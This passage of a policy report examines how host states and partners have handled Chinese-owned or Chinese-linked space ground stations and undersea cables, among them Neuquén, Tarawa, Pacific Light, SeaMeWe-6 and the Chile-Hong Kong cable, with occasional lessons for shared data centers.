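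The delegation went in April, led by Milei's chief of staff. It included officials from the foreign ministry and other ministries, the communications regulator and CONAE. On the same trip, officials toured the European Space Agency's deep-space station in Malargüe, in Mendoza province. This let Argentina present the visits as equal treatment of foreign operators.

The government published no findings. It also couldn't establish which of the Chinese staff were soldiers, and Mondino drew criticism for explaining this by saying that Chinese people are "all the same". Passports and visa applications would have been better evidence than appearance, but neither reliably shows military rank.

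Ellis thinks the silence proves little either way. The Chinese operators had ample warning and could have hidden anything embarrassing. If the Argentine experts found something, they had good reason not to reveal it. He describes the visit as a first step toward regular contact and a signal that Milei would assert Argentina's authority more than earlier governments had. But the previous government had already assured the Senate that its controls were "regular and permanent".

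Ellis worries mainly that in a war between China and the United States, the station could help locate American satellites, intercept their signals, or relay data to Chinese forces. A 35-meter dish turns slowly and covers only a tiny patch of sky, so it is a poor tool for following satellites in low orbits, but it could pick up faint signals from those in high orbits. Even a perfect inspection would not settle this objection, because seeing the antenna follow a lunar probe in peacetime does not show how it would be used in a war.

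Argentina could learn more about the Neuquén station by using the Norwegian method of comparing steering records with satellite orbits. The method would suit Neuquén well, since anyone can calculate where the Moon and Mars are. The 2014 text doesn't forbid Argentina from asking for the records, though China could call a formal demand interference.

Outsiders argue about the station with little direct evidence. *Pulling Latin America into China's Orbit*, a report by the US House Select Committee on China, concluded that Chinese space sites in the region form an integrated network with both civilian and military uses. The committee worked from Chinese-language reports, news articles, government documents and academic research. These sources can help show what the Chinese armed forces might want from an antenna in Patagonia, but not what the antenna has done. *CCP Inc. in Argentina*, a study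 by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that close ties to the Chinese state bring companies material support abroad but also make their hosts suspicious.

### An upgrade request and a stalled telescope

In August 2026 the Argentine government was considering a Chinese request to add equipment at the Neuquén station. Aguilera reported in *La disputa entre EEUU y China llega otra vez a Neuquén* that an Air Force review had found no evidence of a new antenna, but had found a significant upgrade that could serve both civilian and military purposes. The following month, ANBariloche's *La radiografía técnica definitiva de la estación espacial China en Neuquén* (2026) presented an analysis by Néstor Vidal, a technical expert, who compared American suspicions with the technical evidence, including radio-frequency audits. Such audits can show which frequencies a station uses, and so whether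 it transmits on any it shouldn't, but they reveal much less about an antenna that is only receiving.

The upgrade request gives Argentina a chance to ask for better terms. The 2014 agreement exempts the new equipment from taxes, but the government evidently still thinks it can review the request before the equipment is installed. It could approve the upgrade in return for steering records or regular visits. A data center would give its host such chances more often, because its owners will want newer chips every few years.

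Argentina has been much tougher on an unfinished project in San Juan province, farther north. Chinese astronomers have worked there with Argentine partners since a 1989 agreement on an observing station. In late 2023, China began work on the China-Argentina Radio Telescope, a 40-meter dish that would give its astronomers a view of the southern sky. Argentine media reported in 2025 that customs had held up parts for the telescope and that the agreement behind the project had expired without being renewed.

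The telescope was still stalled in mid-2026. A Chinese diplomat told the National University of San Juan in June that China still supported it, according to Tiempo de San Juan's *China ratificó su respaldo al radiotelescopio de Barreal*. By August the university was drafting a new agreement that it hoped would restart the work (SanJuan8's *Del radiotelescopio a la inteligencia artificial*).

The telescope has a clearer scientific purpose than the Neuquén station and a local university as a partner. It still fared worse because it lacked Neuquén's two protections, a 50-year agreement approved by Congress and an antenna that was working years before Milei took office. The government could stop the San Juan telescope just by leaving parts in port and a document unsigned. This hurt the university as well as China, since both had put years of work into a telescope that can't observe anything.

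### Tarawa, 1997 to 2003

China's station in Kiribati operated for a much shorter time. It opened in 1997 on South Tarawa, close to the equator, where it could track Chinese spacecraft over the central Pacific. Some outsiders suspected that it was also used to monitor American missile tests at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands about 1,000 kilometers away. China denied this.

The station became an issue in Kiribati's elections of 2002 and 2003. The Chinese ambassador had acknowledged a small donation to a cooperative linked to the president, Teburoro Tito, and the opposition demanded to see the lease. Anote Tong won the presidency in July 2003, and on November 7 his government recognized Taiwan.

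Beijing doesn't keep diplomatic relations with any government that recognizes Taiwan. Its diplomats spent about three weeks urging Tong to change his mind. China then broke off relations and dismantled its station, only weeks after its first crewed spaceflight. Kiribati had not accused the operators of spying or of breaching the lease, and it didn't need to expel anyone because China left under its own policy.

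China lost its only ground station in that part of the Pacific and had to rely on tracking ships there. Kiribati, a country of fewer than 100,000 people, lost Chinese aid but could afford the change because it gained aid from Taiwan. It switched its recognition back to Beijing in 2019, sixteen years after the station closed.

The same rule would apply in Argentina, regardless of what the 2014 agreement says about five years' notice. But Argentina is far less likely to test it, because China bought $7.93 billion of its goods in 2022 and Taiwan could not easily buy that much.

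### The Swedish contracts

China rented antennas from the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation (SSC). On September 21, 2020, SSC said it would not renew its Chinese contracts or take new Chinese business. The contracts had given China access to antennas in Sweden, Chile and Australia since at least 2011, according to Business Recorder. Reuters reported that they covered weather and earth-monitoring satellites, but SSC wouldn't say how many satellites it helped to operate.

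SSC did not accuse China of wrongdoing. Its head of communications, Anni Bolenius, said the geopolitical situation had changed since the company signed the contracts and that it was now harder to assess where in China it could do business. In a separate statement, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China will lose access to Australian space tracking station after contract expires*, SSC referred to the "complexity of the Chinese market" and said it would focus mainly on other markets.

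SSC's sites suggest a more practical reason for not renewing China's contracts. BusinessLIVE's *Swedish Space Corporation will not renew space-tracking contract with China* (2020) reports that the antenna China used in Western Australia stood next to an SSC station used mainly by the United States, including NASA. In Chile, CLTC rented space for two antennas at SSC's Santiago station. Ellis, citing CSIS research, says SSC was contractually required to keep the armed forces from using them but couldn't do so. A landlord that can't monitor how a tenant uses its antennas has a good reason to let the lease run out, especially if the tenant's rival is also a customer.

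Accounts differ on how much notice China got. Bolenius said that such contracts typically last about ten years, so a 2011 contract would end around 2021. According to Go Taikonauts (2020), Chinese space insiders responded that the Australian contract had at least a decade left and that nobody from China had used or visited the site for years. Both could be true if the companies had already extended the contract. The insiders had an interest in playing down the loss, and SSC's announcement gave no end date.

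Either way, SSC kept its existing promises. China had time to move its work to other stations, and SSC gave up an undisclosed amount of future income. The host governments of Chile and Australia didn't have to decide anything, because SSC, a company from a third country, had ended China's access on their soil. The Australian government didn't answer questions about SSC's decision that day.

### How secure each arrangement was

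The table leaves out the San Juan telescope, which never became a working installation.

| | Neuquén | Tarawa | Swedish contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could end China's use | Either government, for a proven cause | Either government, in practice | SSC, when a contract ran out |
| What happened | China still operates the station | China left in 2003 | SSC announced in 2020 that it would not renew |
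| Stated reason | None | Kiribati recognized Taiwan | Geopolitical change |
| Notice | Five years, if anyone gives it | About three weeks | The remaining life of each contract |
| Who bore the cost | Argentina, in lost taxes and weak oversight | China lost its station, Kiribati its Chinese aid | China lost access, SSC lost income |

The long agreement in Argentina clearly helped China, but its length doesn't fully explain the difference. Kiribati could replace Chinese aid with Taiwan's, and SSC could sell its antenna time to others, but Argentina could not easily replace Chinese trade and credit. Macri and Milei both criticized the deal they inherited but kept it.

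China's security in Neuquén also hurt its reputation. Because Argentina can't show that it checks the station, China can't point to a credible inspector when Washington accuses it of spying. KSAT, on Svalbard, can at least point to Nkom's reports. An operator with nothing to hide would gain from letting the host examine its steering records, while revealing very little about its missions.

Owners who build ground stations abroad have good reason to want long notice before an agreement ends, because they cannot cheaply move a 35-meter dish and its foundations, whereas a renter can switch its satellites' traffic to another antenna. Argentina could have granted China the same five years' notice and still asked for antenna logs, regular visits and a neutral arbitrator, because none of these would have made the investment less secure. Argentina had the most leverage to get them before August 2014,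 when China still needed a site and did not yet have permission to start building.

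## The Pacific Light cable and its excluded owner

When the Swedish Space Corporation let its contracts lapse, China lost access to antennas it had only rented. In the same year, Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), a Chinese-owned firm in Hong Kong, lost the use of four fiber pairs that it owned in a new six-pair cable across the Pacific. By 2020 ships had already laid most of the cable, but the US government opposed letting it connect to Hong Kong, or letting PLDC use it at all.

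### Three applicants become two

In September 2016, Google, Facebook (now Meta) and PLDC agreed to build the cable together. According to Lightwave's *Facebook, Google, PLDC back construction of the Pacific Light Cable Network*, they planned a direct 12,800-kilometer line between Hong Kong and Los Angeles that would be ready by the summer of 2018 and have more capacity than any other trans-Pacific route. By the time they applied for a US license on April 21, 2017, the plan also included branches to Taiwan and the Philippines.

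PLDC's majority owner was Dr. Peng Telecom & Media Group, a Shanghai-listed company that US officials described as the fourth-largest telecommunications provider in China. Yicai Global reported that Dr. Peng was planning to pay $90 million for 93 percent of PLDC's holding company.

The partners needed a license under the 1921 act that Congress passed after the Miami dispute. The FCC has handled these licenses for the president since 1954. While it considered the application, it gave the partners temporary permission to build, connect and test the American end, and renewed that permission several times. This did not guarantee a license, so the partners were spending money on a cable they might never get to use.

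Team Telecom, the nickname for a committee of the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, conducted the security review. The committee, led by the Justice Department, examines foreign participation in US telecommunications, but it can only advise the FCC, which makes the decision. It worked informally until April 2020, when President Donald Trump established it by executive order. In October 2019 the FCC (2019) assured Senator Rick Scott, who had written about the cable, that it was seeking the security agencies' views as usual.

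Mauldin (2020) reported in *About That PLCN Delay* that by February 2020 Google and Facebook had asked the FCC to let them switch on the Taiwan and Philippines parts of the cable while the rest waited. In April, the FCC allowed Google to open the Taiwan route for six months. In return, Google accepted a provisional national security agreement, a contract in which a license holder takes on security duties toward the US government.

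Team Telecom gave its advice on the full application on June 17, 2020, in *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020), which the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, filed on its behalf. The committee advised the FCC to refuse the connection to Hong Kong and to refuse PLDC and Dr. Peng as owners. It recommended approving the American owners and the routes to Taiwan and the Philippines if those owners first signed security agreements.

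This gave Google and Meta a way to save their own fiber pairs by dropping PLDC. The FCC gave the applicants until August 6 to object, in a letter it published as *Comment Cycle Established* (2020). On August 27 all three withdrew the application, and the same day Google and Meta filed a new one without PLDC or Hong Kong. The FCC therefore never had to rule on the Hong Kong connection or on the evidence against PLDC.

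Dropping Hong Kong did not satisfy the agencies either. In April 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) told the FCC that the risk of the new plan "cannot be mitigated by standard mitigation measures" and that a second review would begin. The department didn't say what the remaining risk was. The review was supposed to take 90 days, but the agencies didn't send the FCC their proposed conditions until late October.

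Google and Meta signed their final security agreements in December 2021, and the FCC granted the license on January 26, 2022, 57 months after the first application. When it announced the agreements, the Justice Department credited recent reforms with helping Team Telecom resolve such cases in good time, though even the second application took 17 months.

### Risk without an incident

The U.S. Department of Justice published the government's reasons in a June 2020 press release. Some concerned China in general, and here the agencies pointed to Chinese efforts to obtain the personal data of millions of Americans and to Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services. The agencies also said that undersea cables now carry far more data worth stealing.

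The agencies also cited Dr. Peng's relationship with Chinese intelligence and security services, questions about whether the company had obeyed US law when it acquired other telecommunications assets, and PLDC's links to the state-owned carrier China Unicom.

The agencies also objected to the route because a fast, high-capacity cable to Hong Kong would draw American traffic bound for other parts of Asia through Chinese territory. Beijing had decided only weeks earlier to impose a national security law on Hong Kong, as Elegant (2020) explained in Fortune. The agencies expected Chinese intelligence services to be able to work openly in the city.

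The announcement cited no detected interception on this cable. There could hardly have been one, because the FCC had never allowed the Hong Kong connection to carry commercial traffic. The agencies based their case on what the owner and the landing place would make possible. That is a reasonable way to judge equipment that may be in use for 25 years, since proof might come only long after the damage. But this test gives an owner little chance to clear itself. Whatever PLDC showed about its past, it couldn't prove that Beijing would never give it an order.

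The objection to the route can also be challenged. Google and Meta listed other cables that already linked the United States with Taiwan and the Philippines, to show that theirs would not dominate the market. These included Trans-Pacific Express, which also lands in mainland China, and Asia-America Gateway, which also lands in Hong Kong. Refusing Pacific Light's connection left those older links in place. The agencies could reply that a new direct cable would have drawn much more traffic through Hong Kong. That argument would apply whoever owned the cable, so it depends less on what was known about PLDC than the rest of their case does.

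### Four pairs that nobody may use

The license shows that owning part of a cable can be very different from being able to use it. According to the FCC (2022), the main trunk runs 11,806 kilometers from Los Angeles to a branching unit in the western Pacific, where a branch splits off to the Philippines. The Taiwan branch splits off at another unit along the way. The trunk has six fiber pairs.

| Owner | Fiber pairs | Votes on the main trunk | Licensed use |
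|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 16.67 percent | United States to Taiwan |
| Meta | 1 | 16.67 percent | United States to the Philippines |
| PLDC | 4 | The rest, about two-thirds | None |

The votes concern equipment that every fiber pair needs, such as the power supply, the repeaters and the branching units. PLDC formally has enough votes to outvote Google and Meta together, but the two companies told the FCC that PLDC may not use its investment to interfere with their rights or with the shared equipment. PLDC kept its title to four pairs, but the license holders operate the cable without PLDC.

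The FCC designated PLDC's four pairs as not operational. The builders designed each pair to carry at least 24 terabits per second, so two-thirds of the cable's capacity, 96 of 144 terabits per second, is idle. Google controls access to PLDC's pairs in the United States and has to make sure nobody can use them to serve Hong Kong.

The line from the last branching unit to Hong Kong also exists, but the license holders have disconnected it from the system. Google set one branching unit to send all traffic on its fiber pair to Taiwan, and Meta agreed to set the other to send all traffic on its pair to the Philippines. The companies argued that the cable is therefore not connected to Hong Kong within the meaning of the 1921 act.

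Because the barrier depends partly on settings, the government also had to control changes to them. Google must notify the agencies at least 15 days before planned work that would alter a branching unit's configuration, and they can refuse. Google also may not connect its fiber pair directly to any cable between Taiwan and Hong Kong, or arrange its equipment to have the same effect. These rules prevent a direct fiber link, but a message can still travel from Taiwan to Hong Kong over ordinary networks.

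The government made PLDC's partners promise to keep PLDC out as a condition of using their own property. PLDC did not sign the security agreements and does not hold the license, and the government didn't seize its fibers or give it orders. This probably left PLDC with nobody easy to sue, because the government could say it had taken nothing and the partners could say they couldn't get a license any other way.

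### Cages at the American end

The cable comes ashore at El Segundo, near Los Angeles, in a landing station that belongs to Equinix. Each of the cable's three owners has its own cage there, a locked enclosure for the terminal equipment that serves its fiber pairs. A fourth cage holds the equipment that all the pairs share, including the power feed.

Google must approve everyone who enters any of the four cages. PLDC's staff therefore can't enter the company's own cage in California without Google's permission, and Google has promised the government not to give PLDC access to the equipment. Even Meta, which competes with Google, needs Google's approval to enter its own cage.

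The landlord's access is limited as well. Equinix staff may enter for only three reasons:

- to do maintenance that Google has asked for, following its instructions
- to do work unrelated to the cable, after notifying Google and giving it the chance to supervise
- to deal with an emergency

The lease runs for 20 years, and Google alone can extend it for the life of the cable. FCC rules at the time required the owner of a landing station to hold a license. The FCC waived this requirement for Equinix because the company could not significantly affect how the cable operated.

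Commercial data centers already separate customers with cages, and several owners of AI chips could share a hall the same way. But locks don't stop anyone from reaching a machine over a network, so the security agreements define access to include reading data and changing settings remotely, as well as touching the equipment. The shared cage is also a weak point, because whoever can enter it can cut the power to every owner's fibers. At El Segundo, Google has that access, and the government had chosen to trust Google and could punish it.

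### What Google and Meta promised

Google's duties are set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* (2021) with the company, and Meta signed a nearly identical *National Security Agreement* for the Philippines route. The main duties are:

- **Cutting the traffic.** Each company must be able to stop traffic to and from the United States on its part of the cable within 24 hours of a government notice, by disconnecting circuits on American soil.
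- **Keeping PLDC out.** PLDC may not operate equipment, manage the network or see the companies' confidential information about the cable. Even financial data about the cable needs government approval before it goes to PLDC. The companies may not agree to a larger share for PLDC, and must report within 48 hours if it tries to influence their business in a way meant to harm the cable.
- **Vetting staff.** The agencies approve the people who may enter without an escort, and can have anyone removed from the list of staff with remote access. A security officer, who must be a US citizen living in the United States, handles the agencies' concerns.
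- **Approving equipment and suppliers.** The companies list each item's maker and model, and the agencies can block a new supplier or a planned change to the equipment.
- **Operating from the United States.** Control centers that can change the American equipment must be on US soil, though the agencies can make an exception for Meta.
- **Allowing inspections.** Officials may visit on 48 hours' notice, or with none in an urgent case, and have unimpeded access to the information, facilities and staff they need. Meta gets 10 days' notice for sites abroad.
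- **Paying for audits.** Once a year the agencies may demand an outside audit at the company's expense, and they approve both the auditor and the method.
- **Reporting.** The companies report security incidents within 48 hours. Every year they also report on their compliance and assess the risk to sensitive data, including after it leaves the cable.
- **Spreading traffic across Asia.** The companies must work toward more interconnection points in countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and offer to brief the agencies on progress twice a year.

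The last duty does little to secure this cable. It addresses the concern about Hong Kong as a hub. The government used the license to influence how two companies build their networks in other countries.

These inspection rights are broader than Norway's on Svalbard, because they cover suppliers, staff and settings as well as records. The agreements are also public, unlike the classified one at Pine Gap. But only the US government can use the rights. The agreements give Taiwan and the Philippines, which host the other ends of the cable, no part in the inspections, even though American officials may visit facilities there.

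The agreements also require Google and Meta to keep communications to, from and within the United States available in response to lawful American demands, such as court orders. US officials had objected to PLDC partly because Chinese law could compel its parent to help the state. American demands have to follow published statutes and often need a judge's approval, which the agencies would say is the difference that matters. A foreign partner would still notice that the United States had kept for itself a kind of access that it feared another government would have.

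If a company breaks its promises, the agencies can ask the FCC to revoke the license or disable the route, and can seek to bar the company from government contracts. Under the license, any breach is also grounds for declaring it "terminated without further action" by the FCC. A company could argue in court that this clause can't take away its right to notice and a hearing under the 1921 act.

The termination clause also applies equally to a late report and to letting PLDC into the station. Few officials would shut down a major cable over a late report, so the smaller penalties are more likely to influence everyday behavior, as with KSAT's license on Svalbard.

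The government still relies on these agreements. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) let a Meta subsidiary open another cable, Anjana, under a provisional agreement while the two sides negotiated the final terms. Meta had applied for the license in April 2023. Anjana runs to Spain, an American ally, so the agreements are no longer just a response to Chinese owners.

### PLDC's money

PLDC did not respond when Elegant asked for comment on the recommendation in June 2020. Its parent company, Dr. Peng, responded in filings to the Shanghai stock exchange on February 22, 2022, less than a month after Google and Meta got their license. Dr. Peng wrote that the chance of a US license was "extremely low due to the international situation", according to Quartz. It also pointed to recent American bans on China Telecom and China Unicom, but it did not answer the security allegations.

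Dr. Peng announced that it was selling all of PLDC for $160 million, at a loss of 1.72 billion yuan, or about $272 million. If the loss is the difference between the sale price and PLDC's book value, Dr. Peng had valued PLDC at about $430 million and would recover a little more than a third of that.

The buyer was Meister United, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands six months earlier with $50,000 in capital. F.I.T. Ventures, a Montreal firm that manages a family's wealth, was to provide the money. Alan Mauldin, research director at TeleGeography, told Quartz that he didn't understand why anyone would buy the stake when regulatory uncertainty made it so hard to value.

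Dr. Peng's creditors were another obstacle to the deal. According to Capacity's *Chinese investor sells stake in Hong Kong-US cable for $160m* (2022), Dr. Peng had pledged more than 95 percent of PLDC's shares to Haitong International, an investment bank in Hong Kong. Dr. Peng had also pledged to its dollar bondholders the $243 million that PLDC owed it.

It is unclear whether the sale closed. In a 2024 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Dr. Peng reported years of heavy losses, frozen bank accounts and more short-term debt than short-term assets. PLDC was at most one cause of these problems, because the company had other troubles, including a 188 million yuan investment that it could not trace.

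Capacity suggested that a Canadian investor might make US approval easier, and some observers thought engineers could turn the Hong Kong end into a separate cable within Asia. A new owner would still have faced the same barrier at first, because the security agreements name PLDC, not Dr. Peng. The agreements commit the two sides to discuss changes if PLDC stops owning part of the cable, but if PLDC were sold, it would still own the same four fiber pairs. Either side could cite changed circumstances and ask for new terms, but the agencies would not have to accept them.

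The obvious buyers for the four fiber pairs are Google and Meta, which already have a license and control the American end. They would need the FCC's permission to use the extra fibers, but the current owner can't use them to reach the United States, and few other buyers could. Neither the license nor the security agreements require Google and Meta to make an offer. Partners in a shared data center could agree at the start on a price at which the others must buy out any owner that a government shuts out. Without such a term, the remaining partners have little reason to hurry, and the excluded owner's position worsens as its equipment ages.

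## Pressure from outside: SeaMeWe-6 and the Chile to Hong Kong cable

The US government could shut PLDC out of the Pacific Light cable because the cable landed in California. SeaMeWe-6, a cable from Singapore to France, does not land in the United States, and neither would the cable that the state-owned carrier China Mobile wants to lay from Chile to Hong Kong. The US government therefore had no license it could deny to either cable. It still changed who built SeaMeWe-6, and its pressure on Chile has helped keep the Chile to Hong Kong cable on hold.

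### The choice of builder

SeaMeWe-6, short for South East Asia–Middle East–Western Europe 6, is about 19,200 kilometers long and has ten fiber pairs. A consortium of more than a dozen companies agreed to pay for it. Its early members included Microsoft, the French carrier Orange, Singtel of Singapore, Bharti Airtel of India, and China's three big state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. Reuters interviewed six people involved in the contract to reconstruct how the builder was chosen. These people spoke anonymously, but US officials confirmed offering grants and lobbying through US embassies.

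HMN Tech, a Chinese firm whose predecessor was majority-owned by Huawei, offered to build SeaMeWe-6 for about $500 million, helped by Chinese government subsidies. The American firm SubCom wanted closer to $750 million. The consortium's members had to choose a builder by consensus, and Microsoft, Orange and Bharti Airtel worried about how the U.S. government would react to HMN Tech. But the members found the lower price hard to turn down, and in mid-2020 they verbally agreed on HMN Tech, with SubCom in reserve.

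SubCom already had loans from the US Export-Import Bank to support its bid, and it asked the Commerce Department for help. US ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to the local carriers in the consortium. The US Trade and Development Agency offered five carriers training grants in return for choosing SubCom. Telecom Egypt and a Bharti Airtel company got $1 million each, and carriers in Djibouti, Sri Lanka and the Maldives got $600,000 each.

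American diplomats also warned carriers that HMN Tech could soon face US sanctions. They said sanctions would stop American technology companies, the biggest likely customers for the cable's capacity, from using it. One Asian executive told Reuters that US officials "said we'd go bankrupt" and handed over a printed spreadsheet that showed the cable becoming almost worthless.

By the end of 2020, carriers from Bangladesh, India, Sri Lanka, France and Egypt were having second thoughts, mostly because they feared sanctions. The grants probably mattered less, since they totaled $3.8 million, which was small compared with the gap between the two bids.

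### How a threat changes a price

In February 2021 the consortium asked both firms for a final offer. SubCom came down to about $600 million and HMN Tech to $475 million. Microsoft, Singtel and Orange argued that SubCom's offer was now better, given the risk of sanctions. The three Chinese carriers strongly disagreed.

SubCom's bid was higher, but the risk of sanctions could make it the cheaper choice. If sanctions would make an HMN Tech cable worthless, the owners' expected loss is the price of that cable multiplied by the chance of sanctions. SubCom is cheaper if that loss is larger than the gap between the bids.

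| | First bids | Final bids |
|---|---|---|
| HMN Tech | $500 million | $475 million |
| SubCom | $750 million | $600 million |
| Gap | $250 million | $125 million |
| Chance of sanctions at which the two cost the same | 50 percent | 26 percent |

At the first prices, choosing SubCom made financial sense only if a member thought sanctions more likely than not. At the final prices, a chance of a little over one in four was enough. SubCom's discount therefore mattered as much as the warnings. The threshold would be lower for a member that also counted the income it would lose while waiting for a replacement cable, and higher for one that expected sanctions to drive away only some of the customers.

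The members had no independent way to estimate this risk, because the government that warned them of sanctions would also decide whether to impose them. In December 2021 the Commerce Department put HMN Tech on its trade blacklist, citing the company's plans to acquire American technology for the Chinese military. The listing restricted what HMN Tech could buy from American suppliers, which is narrower than the ban on American customers that the diplomats had described. But a builder that couldn't buy American parts might also have trouble maintaining a cable for 25 years.

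Another HMN Tech project suggests that the spreadsheet was too pessimistic. The Peace cable, which HMN Tech built and its parent company owns, also connects Asia with France, and it went into service in 2022 despite the blacklisting. That doesn't show how much capacity American companies were willing to buy on it.

### The vote and the departures

The members were still deadlocked in late 2021, when the Singtel executive who chaired the cable committee urged them to vote before the deal collapsed. China Telecom and China Mobile threatened to leave and withdraw their money. The majority chose SubCom anyway, and SubCom announced the contract in February 2022. The White House took some of the credit in a fact sheet that June.

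China Telecom and China Mobile, which were due to own a combined 20 percent of the cable, then left. Three people told Reuters that the Chinese government would not approve the two companies' involvement with SubCom as the builder. China Unicom stayed. Two new members, from Malaysia and Indonesia, joined, and some of the original members bought larger shares. Total Telecom reported that one member called the loss of the two carriers "important but not critical".

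A 20 percent share of the $600 million cable cost $120 million, which the other carriers had to cover, though they also got the capacity. The Chinese carriers' threat to leave failed because other carriers wanted their share. Moving from consensus to a majority vote also mattered, since any one of the Chinese carriers could have blocked a consensus. Companies that plan to share a data center might want to decide in advance whether to choose suppliers by consensus or majority vote.

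The two carriers that left SeaMeWe-6 lost their ownership and votes. According to Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*, they can still lease capacity on the cable. PLDC kept ownership of four fiber pairs but lost the use of them, which was a much heavier penalty for a carrier that mainly wants to move its customers' data.

### Suspicion of the builder

SeaMeWe-6 doesn't come ashore in China, so Washington's usual objection to a Chinese landing didn't apply. A senior State Department official told Reuters that HMN Tech could have hidden remote surveillance equipment inside the cable, but gave no evidence.

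Any builder is well placed to tamper with a cable, because owners rarely see the inside of a repeater once it is on the seabed. In Reuters' *Inside the Subsea Cable Firm Secretly Helping America Take on China*, the US Navy confirmed that a new cable runs to Diego Garcia, an island with a military base in the Indian Ocean, although it wouldn't discuss the American builder SubCom. A Chinese carrier could reasonably distrust a builder with close ties to the American military.

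China has already made a similar objection. According to two consultants, it delayed a license for another cable, Southeast Asia-Japan 2, to pass through the South China Sea. They said China was concerned that the cable's Japanese manufacturer, NEC, might insert spy equipment. NEC says it does not do this. Meta is an investor in the cable, so the delay also hurt an American company.

The SeaMeWe-6 members could have sent engineers to HMN Tech's factory to open a sample of repeaters before they were shipped. This would have cost far less than $125 million, but the inspection couldn't have covered every repeater or later changes to the software that manages the cable. It also wouldn't have removed the risk of sanctions, which didn't depend on anyone finding a hidden device.

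HMN Tech's business shrank. According to TeleGeography, the firm supplied 18 percent of the cable, by length, that entered service in the four years before 2023, but only 7 percent of the cable then in development. Reuters counted at least six private cable deals in the Asia-Pacific region over those years in which the US government either kept HMN Tech from winning the work or forced owners to reroute or abandon a link with China.

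### The East Micronesia tender

The World Bank met the same problem on a much smaller cable, meant to connect Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia. HMN Tech was one of the bidders, and two people involved told Reuters that US officials used diplomatic pressure to keep the company out. The tender ended in 2021 without a winner, and the bank said the bids didn't meet its requirements. That may be true, but ending the tender also spared the bank from choosing between its own rules on open bidding and its largest shareholder, the United States. In December 2021 the United States, Australia and Japan promised to pay for a cable on the same route, which was more than the SeaMeWe-6 members got in return for paying a higher price. The three governments were still meeting to "push forward" the project in March 2023.

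### A decree that lasted two days

Chile and China have discussed a direct cable for about ten years. Chile proposed a line from Valparaíso to Shanghai in January 2016, and the two governments signed a memorandum and commissioned early studies. Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador, writes in Responsible Statecraft that the project ended after Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, visited Chile in April 2019.

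China Mobile later proposed the Chile-China Express, a cable of nearly 20,000 kilometers from the Valparaíso region to Hong Kong. Convergencia Latina's *China Mobile, China Unicom, China Telecom back Chile-China cable* (2026) lists its backers as the three carriers that had joined SeaMeWe-6. The cable would give Chile another connection and reduce China's dependence on internet routes through North America, according to eNCA's *The Chinese cable that could trip up Chile's new leader*.

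A company that wants to land a cable in Chile needs a concession from the transport and telecommunications ministry. The ministry's telecommunications office, Subtel, reviews the application, and the minister signs a decree. The Comptroller General then has to confirm that the decree is legal before it takes effect. Juan Carlos Muñoz, the minister at the time, says the project would still have needed 12 more permits from other parts of the state.

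Muñoz's ministry signed the decree on January 27, 2026, and annulled it 48 hours later, citing technical errors, according to MercoPress' *Chile* (2026). The Comptroller had not cleared the decree. On the day of the annulment, China's environment ministry approved construction of one section of the cable (Convergencia Latina, *China authorizes submarine cable works to Chile on Jan 29*, 2026), so the Chinese side evidently did not expect a reversal.

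Few people now defend the official reason for the annulment. The US Embassy summoned ministry officials to a meeting right after the approval, according to the Rest of World report *Chile turned to China for an undersea cable. The U.S. said no*. Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president whose term was about to end, later said that he had ordered the reversal after the United States threatened long-term consequences, and that such a decision needed a public debate. Muñoz told CNN Chile that the ministry had to withdraw the decree because of information the Americans had supplied (*Con el diario del lunes yo no hubiese firmado*).

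### Three visas

On February 20, three weeks after Chile annulled the decree, the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on Muñoz, telecommunications undersecretary Claudio Araya, and Araya's chief of staff, Guillermo Petersen. Muñoz says his wife and children lost their visas too. The department accused the officials of knowingly taking part in actions that "compromised critical telecommunications infrastructure" and undermined regional security.

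Since the decree was already dead, the visa restrictions were probably a warning to whoever handled the application next. José Antonio Kast, a right-wing politician whom Washington favored, would become president on March 11, and his officials would have to decide whether to sign a new decree.

The United States can revoke a visa with almost no harm to itself and without proving anything in court. The penalty falls on the people who sign the papers rather than on their country, and most of them have their own reasons to travel to the United States. Sanctions on Chilean exports would have hurt American buyers and angered voters across the political spectrum. Revoking three visas still set off a diplomatic dispute, and Chile sent a formal protest note.

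### What Chile's government had been told

Boric called the visa decision a surprise. The US ambassador, Brandon Judd, told reporters on February 23 that Washington had given specific warnings about the cable and had turned to sanctions only after exhausting diplomacy, according to Newsday (2026). He also accused the Chilean authorities of not being transparent.

The dispute then disrupted the change of government. Kast's team complained that it was getting too little information, and on March 3 he walked out of a handover meeting after accusing Boric of withholding information about the cable, according to AFP's *Chinese cable project opposed by US sparks row in Chile* (2026).

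According to T13's *Cable chino* (2026), Araya and Petersen told the New York Times in August that the government had known since January that the United States would use visas as pressure. By Muñoz's account, the ambassador had also personally told him the project threatened national security. Judd therefore seems to have given warnings, as he said. Boric may have been surprised by the timing, or some of his officials may have known more than he did, but his original version is hard to defend.

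Judd's account also has a weak point. He told reporters that the United States was making no threats, but Boric attributes the annulment to US threats, and the two sanctioned officials describe one that the United States then carried out.

Written warnings would have prevented most of this argument. When Team Telecom opposed the Hong Kong leg of Pacific Light, it filed a public recommendation, and the applicants had a deadline to answer. Chile had no similar process because Subtel, as Muñoz describes its job, reviewed only the technical side of an application. A foreign government with a security concern had no office to send it to, so it took the concern to the minister.

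### The security case and the replies

Washington has published very little to support its case. Judd referred to intrusions into Chilean telecommunications systems by "foreign malicious actors" without giving details. Muñoz, who heard more, said the evidence concerned alleged cyberattacks and seemed weak to him, though he had lost his visa over the project and so had an interest in calling it weak.

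Even good evidence of hacking would support only part of the case against the cable, because if hackers can already break into Chilean networks, they don't need a new cable to do it. The stronger argument is that the cable would give a Chinese state company lasting, legal control over equipment that carries Chilean traffic, and that its far end would be in Hong Kong, where US agencies expect Chinese intelligence to work freely. The agencies made the same argument against PLDC, and it doesn't depend on any past incident.

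The United States may also have an unstated reason to oppose the cable. Traffic between South America and Asia that now crosses North America would travel directly to Hong Kong, out of reach of American authorities. Heine objects that Washington is denying Chile a direct digital connection to the fastest-growing part of the world.

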